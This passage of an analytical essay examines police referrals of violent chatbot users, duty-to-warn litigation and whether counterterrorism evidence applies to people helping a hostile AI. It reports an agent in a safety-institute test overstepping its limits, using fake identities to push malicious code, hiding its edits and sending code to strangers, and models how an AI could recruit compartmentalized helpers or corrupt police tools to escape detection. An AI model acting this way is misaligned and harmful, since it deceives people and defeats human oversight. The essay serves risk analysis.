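The police may have saved the child's life, or they may have jailed a man for typing about things he never meant to do. They hope his phone will show which, for example by revealing whether he contacted a hired killer, as he had apparently told ChatGPT. Police arrested him before July, so he can't be one of the 200. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to including referral counts by country. The most useful figure would be how many of the people it reported had taken a practical step towards an attack.

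The inquiry also received a list of more than 30 violent cases in which the attackers had used AI, with over 70 deaths in total. Tech Against Terrorism, a group that works with the United Nations, compiled it from publicly known cases. The cases include a bombing outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, a school stabbing in Finland that May and an explosion near the Red Fort in Delhi that November, which Tech Against Terrorism links to al-Qaeda.

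AI's contribution to these deaths is unclear. The bomb-maker in the Delhi case allegedly used YouTube as well, and Fishman said he was not surprised that the most widely used chatbot appeared so often. The list is better evidence about detection, since dozens of attackers asked a chatbot questions that somebody might have noticed in time. But it does not include a count of people who asked similar questions and never attacked anyone.

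### Where to set the threshold

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI staff reviewed about ten cases at a meeting and argued about the threshold for reporting users to the police. Investigators wanted to report far more users, while the legal team wanted to give users more privacy. The company warned that unannounced police visits can distress young people and their families.

OpenAI reported a high-school student in Tennessee who seemed to be planning a school shooting. It did not report a teenager in Texas who role-played shooting his teachers and classmates and uploaded a map of his school and pictures of himself with a gun. As far as employees know, he has not hurt anyone. Judging by his conversations, he seemed at least as dangerous as Van Rootselaar did that June, so a reporting rule broad enough to cover her would have covered him too. Reporting him might still have been sensible, given the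 gun and the map.

The cost of a lower threshold rises as it falls, because the most alarming users come first. Suppose that reviewers rank flagged users by how dangerous they seem, that the top 200 include ten future attackers, and that the next 2,000 include five. Reporting only the top group sends the police to 190 people who would never have attacked. Reporting both groups finds five more attackers and sends the police to another 1,995 such people, or

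$$\frac{1995}{5}=399$$

for each additional attacker, compared with 19 for each of the first ten. Many would accept 399 awkward conversations on a doorstep to prevent a school shooting. Few would accept 399 cases like the Brazilian farmer's if he meant nothing by his messages. The right threshold therefore depends on what the police do with a report, which the company doesn't control, and which varies from one country to another. A government that treats protest as terrorism could use the same reports to find dissidents.

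People also tell chatbots things they tell nobody else. If they expect the police to read their messages, some who have violent thoughts but no plan will stop writing to chatbots and will no longer see suggestions to seek support. It is unclear how much these suggestions help. ChatGPT repeatedly pointed Ikner to crisis hotlines, with no visible effect.

OpenAI now initiates most of the reporting itself. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, up from 75 in the previous six months. OpenAI volunteered more than 146 cases in the following three months. A government usually needs a legal order to demand a user's messages, but a company can volunteer them on its own judgement.

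### Lawsuits and duties to report

In April 2026 families of the dead and a 12-year-old survivor of the Tumbler Ridge shooting filed seven lawsuits in a federal court in San Francisco, accusing OpenAI of failing to warn the authorities. British Columbia sued the company in California that September (Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026)). Florida opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the university shooting and later sued it. In October the attorneys general of eight American states also sued, alleging among other things that ChatGPT helps users plan mass shootings (The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026)). OpenAI denies responsibility for its users' violence.

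Much of the Tumbler Ridge litigation depends on whether a chatbot company has a duty to warn. California's supreme court ruled in 1976 that a psychotherapist must take reasonable care to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. The state later limited therapists' liability to threats against reasonably identifiable victims. Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* that OpenAI told the federal court in November that it should not have to meet the therapists' standard.

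A therapist knows a few dozen patients personally, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, many of whom write fiction. But OpenAI's staff had read Van Rootselaar's messages and thought them bad enough to close her account. Even the therapists' standard might not help the families, because it would be hard to argue that her messages identified children at her old school. OpenAI closed the account over scenarios set in a well-known shopping mall, according to The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026).

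Some duties to report already exist. American law requires online companies to report any child sexual abuse material they find, and OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. That duty is easier to apply on a large scale because the images are illegal, whereas a violent conversation usually isn't. The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that store users' content to alert the authorities if they learn of anything that suggests a crime threatening someone's life or safety, but it is less clear whether this covers private conversations with a chatbot. British Columbia's attorney general has asked Canada's federal government to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies can be held liable for harm, which is separate from a duty to report.

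The lawsuits push companies to report more. The relatives of a murdered child have strong reasons to sue a company that kept quiet, while someone who had an unnecessary visit from the police will rarely sue. Companies may therefore do what local American analysts did with suspicious-activity reports, and pass on anything doubtful so that any blame falls on someone else.

### Models that leave no company log

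Companies can't review the conversations of a plotter who doesn't use their services. Developers of open-weight models publish the files needed to run them, so anyone with a suitable computer can use one at home, and the conversation stays on that machine. Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, told the Southport inquiry that people can also remove the safeguards from such models and then ask about attacks as often as they like.

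His group found nearly 30,000 free copies of models without safeguards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to HeadTopics' *UN Group Warns Governments on AI Radicalization Risk*. People now strip the safeguards from the newest models within three days of release, compared with more than three weeks in 2024. Hugging Face's Yacine Jernite replied that open models have many legitimate uses in research, and that laboratories should keep terrorist material out of the training data. A self-described National Socialist was running one of the altered models as a paid chatbot. He may well have logs of his customers' conversations, but he is unlikely to show them to the police.

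The attackers whose conversations are public mostly used whatever chatbot was convenient. Van Rootselaar went straight back to the company that had banned her. But a list of known conversations will mostly miss people who ran a model on their own computers, so it can't show how common they are. As news of the referrals spreads, more plotters may switch to such models, and referrals could then fall even if no fewer people are planning attacks.

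## Whether the record applies to people who help an AI

Nearly all the attackers, spies and saboteurs in the record served a human cause or were paid by other people. How far their cases apply to people who would help a hostile AI depends on who those people might be and how many the AI would need.

### Who might side with an AI

A paper for the British government's 2023 AI safety summit raised the possibility that somebody would deliberately set an AI loose by giving it the goal of preserving itself. Gizmodo's *Advanced AI Could Try to Undermine Human Control* reports that, according to the paper, this could be done by terrorists or by "AI sympathizers" who see advanced machines as a stage of evolution. Gizmodo thought this highly unlikely with the technology of the time. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, is one of many experts who object that such scenarios distract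 from more pressing harms that people could fix.

Some people do hold the sympathizers' view. In September 2025 Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held a symposium in New York on building a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. A researcher from one of the major AI companies said cheerfully that he could accept it if no humans survived, because AIs trained on human writing would carry on the human spirit. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* relays an essay by David A. Price, who calls such people "cheerful apocalyptics". *The Memetics of AI Successionism* predicts that their ideas will spread, because AI's progress and dangers are painful to think about, and believing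 that replacement is desirable, or at least inevitable, takes away the discomfort.

Accepting that AI may one day replace people is very different from breaking the law for an AI that is attacking them. The people at the symposium wanted a successor that deserved to take over, and many of them might well fight one that didn't. People could also help a hostile AI without holding such views. In his Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky imagines AIs winning human allies through deception, blackmail, or a sincere promise to treat them better once the AIs are in charge. A lonely person might help a chatbot out of loyalty, without caring much about its goals.

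There seems to be no survey of how many people would help a hostile AI. The nearest one asks about using AI systems in government policymaking, which is much milder. 98.3 FM The Word's *Four in Ten Young Adults Open to AI-Controlled Government, Survey Finds* reports that 41% of young adults favored this, according to results publicized by the Heartland Institute, an American advocacy group. But someone who thinks software would set the budget better than politicians do may have no wish to help an AI against other people.

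Even a survey that asked people whether they would help a hostile AI would probably fail to measure how many would. If one person in a million would help, a sample of 1,000 people has about one chance in 1,000 of including a helper. In any survey, some respondents answer carelessly or as a joke. If 1% said yes for those reasons, the survey would count about ten helpers, and almost certainly none of them would actually help.

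The only figure for the AI industry itself is an informal one, repeated by a reader in the comments on the blog Astral Codex Ten, that 5–10% of people in AI development would accept being replaced. If that is right, if 100,000 people work in AI development, and if one sympathizer in 1,000 acts, as McCauley and Moskalenko estimate for terrorist causes, there would be between five and ten helpers, all with unusually good access. Every number here is doubtful and the true answer could be zero, but it is reasonable to ask what the police could do about five helpers.

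### Two views of a handful of helpers

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the main reasons to expect policing to fail. He was writing about any technology that might let one person destroy a city, not specifically about people who help an AI. He doubts that states can now reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing something illegal, even if more than 99% of the population strongly opposes it. He also finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a technology whatever the punishment, or more than 8,000 people worldwide.

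Making such people rarer would help less than one might expect. Bostrom thinks that halving their number would cut the risk by perhaps 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many of them it would take to cause a catastrophe. It could be one person or several thousand. Suppose that there are 8,000, and that the number needed is as likely to lie between one and ten as between ten and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. Reducing the 8,000 to 4,000 then prevents a catastrophe only if the number needed lies between those two figures, so the risk falls by

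$$\frac{\log 8000-\log 4000}{\log 8000}\approx 8\%.$$

Karnofsky has a similar worry about AI. Human allies could rent servers and buy property for AIs to use, and because these would officially belong to people, the authorities might find it very hard to detect the danger. He expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough, since in civil wars and revolutions people go from peace to fighting quickly once they see a chance of success. The record is a further reason for pessimism, since the authorities foiled about one in seven of the property crimes in the American data and about one in five of the acts of sabotage linked to Russia.

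*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a response to Karnofsky, suggests that he leaves out geopolitics and how messy events would probably be. In a messier world an AI might depend on more people, any of whom could expose it, but some governments might shelter helpers who were hurting a rival.

One reason to expect the police to succeed is that there would be few dangerous people. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post that disputes Bostrom's argument, says that people who want a catastrophe for its own sake are much rarer than people who use violence for some other purpose. It argues that they would probably also be less competent and less well connected, and that only some would have the means to do great harm. If so, most would need help, and Jensen and colleagues found that plotters who tried to recruit others did much worse. Gill and colleagues found that even lone actors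 usually let someone know what they intend, and Dahl thinks that precise information of this kind is what stops plots. If nearly everyone opposed the AI, a helper would have fewer friends willing to keep quiet.

None of these researchers was writing about people who help an AI, but two points in the blog post would apply to such helpers. First, catastrophes seem possible and some people would like to cause them, yet they keep not happening, so existing precautions may work better than they appear to. Second, governments can bargain with people who use violence as a means to something else. A helper who acted for money or under blackmail might come forward if the police offered him protection, just as Greece offered leniency to members of November 17.

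Both sides could be right about the police and still disagree about the outcome, because they assume different tasks. Bostrom's argument is strongest if one person can do the damage, while the optimists' evidence comes mostly from plots in which people depended on one another.

### One success or five

Suppose that an AI has five helpers, and that the police stop each of them with a probability of 58.2%, the foiled share that Nesser found for jihadist plots in Western Europe. Suppose also that the five cases are independent. If any one helper is enough, the AI fails only if the police stop all five, so the probability that at least one gets through is

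$$1-0.582^5\approx 93\%.$$

If the AI needs all five to succeed, the probability is

$$(1-0.582)^5\approx 1\%.$$

The table repeats the calculation for other detection rates. The 19% in the first row is the foiled share for Russian sabotage in Europe.

| Share of helpers the police stop | AI succeeds if any one of five is enough | AI succeeds if it needs all five |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | More than 99.9% | 35% |
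| 58.2% | 93% | 1% |
| 90% | 41% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 99% | 5% | 1 in 10 billion |

A police force that stops only 19% of helpers defeats a plan that needs all five of its helpers about two times in three. A force that stops 90%, which is better than the rate reported for Jordan, fails to stop a plan that needs only one of the five about two times in five. To hold the AI's chance of success to 5%, the police would have to stop 45% of helpers if the plan needs all five, and 99% if it needs only one. No plausible improvement in policing makes as much difference as changing how many helpers the AI needs.

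The number of people an AI needs depends on the job. For some steps it may need only one, such as a system administrator who gives it a password or an employee who copies a file to an outside computer. Building a weapon or running a factory takes many people, although most of them could be contractors who don't know who is paying them.

The calculation assumes that arresting one helper tells the police nothing about the others. In the Family, the arson group in Oregon, one member's cooperation led to most of the rest. Suppose that every helper whom the police arrest has a 50% chance of naming the other four in time. Someone then gets through only if the police miss at least one helper and none of those arrested talks, which has a probability of

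$$\left(0.418+0.582\times 0.5\right)^5-\left(0.582\times 0.5\right)^5\approx 18\%.$$

Confessions would therefore cut the AI's chance from 93% to 18% if it needed only one success. They would make no difference if it needed all five, because a single arrest would defeat the plan anyway. But a helper can name only people he knows, and an AI could instruct each of the five separately so that none knew the others.

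Helpers' chances of being detected can also be linked even if they don't know one another. For example, they might all use a messaging service that the police either can or can't read. In the extreme case, the police find all five with a probability of 58.2% and otherwise find none, so the AI's chance of success is 42% whether it needs one helper or five. Linked detection helps the police when any one helper would be enough, because a single breakthrough catches them all, but hurts them when the AI needs all five, because they no longer get five separate chances to stop the plan.

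### People who don't know whom they are helping

A person can be essential to a plan without knowing it exists. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, disclosed in August 2026 that an AI agent had tried to get this kind of help. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven AI models. The target was a simulated network, but the agents had access to the real internet, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions directed at real people or organizations.

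Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of the 43 runs in which AISI tested it, or about one in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The agent researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, then created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve its change. When somebody challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under another name. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages and files directly to real people, hoping that they or their AI coding tools would run its code. One member of the public suspected a trap and opened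 the code in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage.

If the maintainer had approved the change, he would have been as useful to the agent as a convinced supporter. He had no extreme views and approving changes was his ordinary work, so neither a check of his past nor a search for people who sympathize with AI would have identified him. He resembles the remote recruits who think they are settling a private quarrel, except that he would not have been breaking the law.

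Protection against this kind of help has to come from the way people check one another's work. Mitchell (2026), in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code*, reports that the case led security specialists to warn about approval processes that rely on one person's judgement. If a reviewer would wrongly accept one malicious change in ten, two reviewers who judge independently would both accept one in 100. The gain is smaller if the second reviewer assumes the first has already checked, and fake identities could encourage that assumption by making it look as if several people had approved the change.

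The incident is weaker evidence about hostile AI than it may sound. The agent was trying to finish the task AISI had given it. In some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible without breaking the rules, although agents also broke the rules in some runs with correct instructions. AISI can't yet tell when the agent knew it was dealing with real people, and it found no evidence of real harm. But it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance.

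### What would help the police

AISI found the problem through its own security monitoring, which on the morning of 28 July flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff had stopped every run within an hour. An AI that writes to helpers has to send its messages from some computer, and whoever operates that computer has a chance to see them, much as a chatbot company can read its logs. By contrast, a Russian officer who recruits a teenager in Odesa uses equipment that the Ukrainian police have no access to.

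The monitoring was still slow. The agents' unauthorized activity had begun on 25 July, and the system that caught it was a general one not designed to monitor such tests. That system would also be useless against an AI running on a computer a helper had rented, or on hardware whose owner did not know the AI was there.

Watching the AI is more promising than watching for people who talk to an AI, because so many people do. In a poll described in Gizmodo's *People Hate AI Even More Than They Hate ICE, Poll Finds* (2026), 56% of respondents said in March 2026 that they used AI platforms such as ChatGPT, up from 48% three months earlier. Police who looked only at people in contact with an AI would still have to consider more than half of the population.

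An AI would also take a risk whenever it approached somebody new. If one person in 100 reported the approach, the chance that nobody would report it is

$$0.99^{100}\approx 37\%$$

after 100 approaches and less than 1% after 500. An officer could then answer the next approach in the recruit's place, or take over a reported conversation, and learn what the AI was asking for. An AI that already knew people well from private conversations could avoid much of this risk by approaching only the few most likely to agree.

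Whether the public would report more helpers than it does terrorists depends partly on whether people agreed that the AI was hostile. Americans are wary of AI but divided. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans want strict regulation, but 46% of Americans are confident that AI acts in the public interest. Between late 2024 and August 2026, that confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans.

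If trust in AI can shift from one political side to the other in less than two years, some people might treat a government's warning about a hostile AI as a partisan claim. Karnofsky also expects the facts to be unclear. He thinks people might know that some AIs were gathering resources and behaving badly without knowing how large the threat was. In 1940, the British had much clearer evidence for their hostility to Germany.

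### What would help the helper

Terrorists who want to kill many people usually need a weapon, and the search for one exposes many of them. An AI's helper might need only a bank account and a computer. He could register a company, rent servers and buy a building legally, and might commit his first crime only when he handed control of something to the AI. Police who looked at him before then would find a small business that used a lot of electricity. Even if they suspected more, they might have no offence to arrest him for and no evidence that would stand up in court.

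Finding the AI behind a human helper would be harder than identifying a foreign intelligence officer. Police can at least name the officer, and may catch him if he travels. An AI might run as copies in many places, so seizing one machine wouldn't necessarily stop the others. But a government that found all the copies could shut them down the same day, which it can't do to a recruiter in Moscow.

Persuasion is cheap to repeat, and this weakens the most comforting number in the table, the 1% chance of success when the AI needs all five helpers. Suppose that the plan has five jobs, that the AI recruits $m$ people for each job, and that one success per job is enough. With the police still stopping 58.2% of helpers independently, the AI's chance is

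$$\left(1-0.582^m\right)^5.$$

The chance that all five jobs get done is 1% with one person per job, 33% with three and 71% with five. Twenty-five ordinary recruits would therefore usually succeed at a detection rate that stops five almost every time.

The spare recruits help only if they can't expose one another. If each of the 25 knew all the others, and half of those arrested talked, the chance that nobody exposed the group would be about one in 5,000. Some jobs also have no spare recruits. If only three people in the world have the access an AI needs, it can't recruit a fourth, however persuasive it is.

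The last difference is that a hostile AI might influence the tools police use to look for its helpers, since police forces increasingly use AI to sort tips and search records. This has no real parallel in the history of terrorism. In Karnofsky's scenario, hostile AIs cooperate with the AIs that people are using for protection. Less dramatically, *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* notes that attackers can easily fool current image classifiers.

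Suppose the police stop 99% of helpers when their tools work and none when the tools have been corrupted, and there is a 5% chance of corruption. If the AI needs only one of five helpers to get through, the possibility of corruption raises its chance of success from about 5% to about 10%. If it needs all five, its chance rises from one in 10 billion to 5%. Tools that fail for every helper at once take away the protection that comes from the AI needing many people. A call from a suspicious neighbour to an officer who writes it down on paper would not fail in the same way.

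### What the search would cost

Bostrom describes what it might take to make policing reliable enough. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everybody wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an official, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that covering the whole world at $140 a person a year could cost less than 1% of its economic output. He also mentions imprisoning anyone with more than a 1% probability of attempting to destroy a city. He expects that after the loss of a few cities, the public would accept jailing 100 innocent people for every real plotter.

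Even that ratio would be very hard to reach. In a country of 50 million people where one in a million would help an AI, there are 50 helpers. The 500,000 innocent people whom the 99% accurate test flagged in the earlier example would amount to 10,000 for each helper. To bring this down to 100, the search could be wrong about no more than one innocent person in 10,000, and the country would still imprison 5,000 of them. If it caught 99% of the helpers, the chance that it would miss at least one is

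$$1-0.99^{50}\approx 39\%.$$

If one helper could cause the catastrophe, the country would have paid this price and still have faced it about two times in five.

Bostrom does not recommend building the system. He acknowledges that it could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority crush unpopular ways of life, and he leaves open whether its benefits would outweigh its costs. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that the costs would probably be greater. Even if well-meaning people ran the system with democratic consent, it would discourage unusual ideas, which often form in private. A system that seemed to work could also lead governments to neglect other precautions. Anyone who wanted to cause great harm would have a reason to seek a job running it.

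Another problem with searching for an AI's helpers is that the most obvious suspects would be people with lawful opinions and habits, such as the guests at Faggella's symposium, campaigners for AI rights and people who regard a chatbot as a close friend. Some would work at AI companies, where employees who resented the search might become less willing to report a colleague who really was helping an AI. Britain made a similar mistake in 1940 when it interned Jewish refugees as possible German agents.

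The narrower measures proposed in these debates are much less burdensome. Bostrom suggests background checks and monitoring for staff in the most dangerous laboratories, and limiting some equipment to a few closely watched providers. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* suggests similar measures for anyone with access to dangerous knowledge. The burden falls on people who chose the work and can leave it. However, such checks failed to expose Klaus Fuchs. Applying this approach to AI would mean identifying jobs that allow one person to do great damage and changing them to require two people.

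Some searches can also reveal less about the innocent. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* describes a method by Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford for comparing encrypted lists, such as lists of the phones near several crime scenes. Police see only the numbers that appear on every list, instead of all the numbers. But they still have to question anyone who happened to be near every scene.
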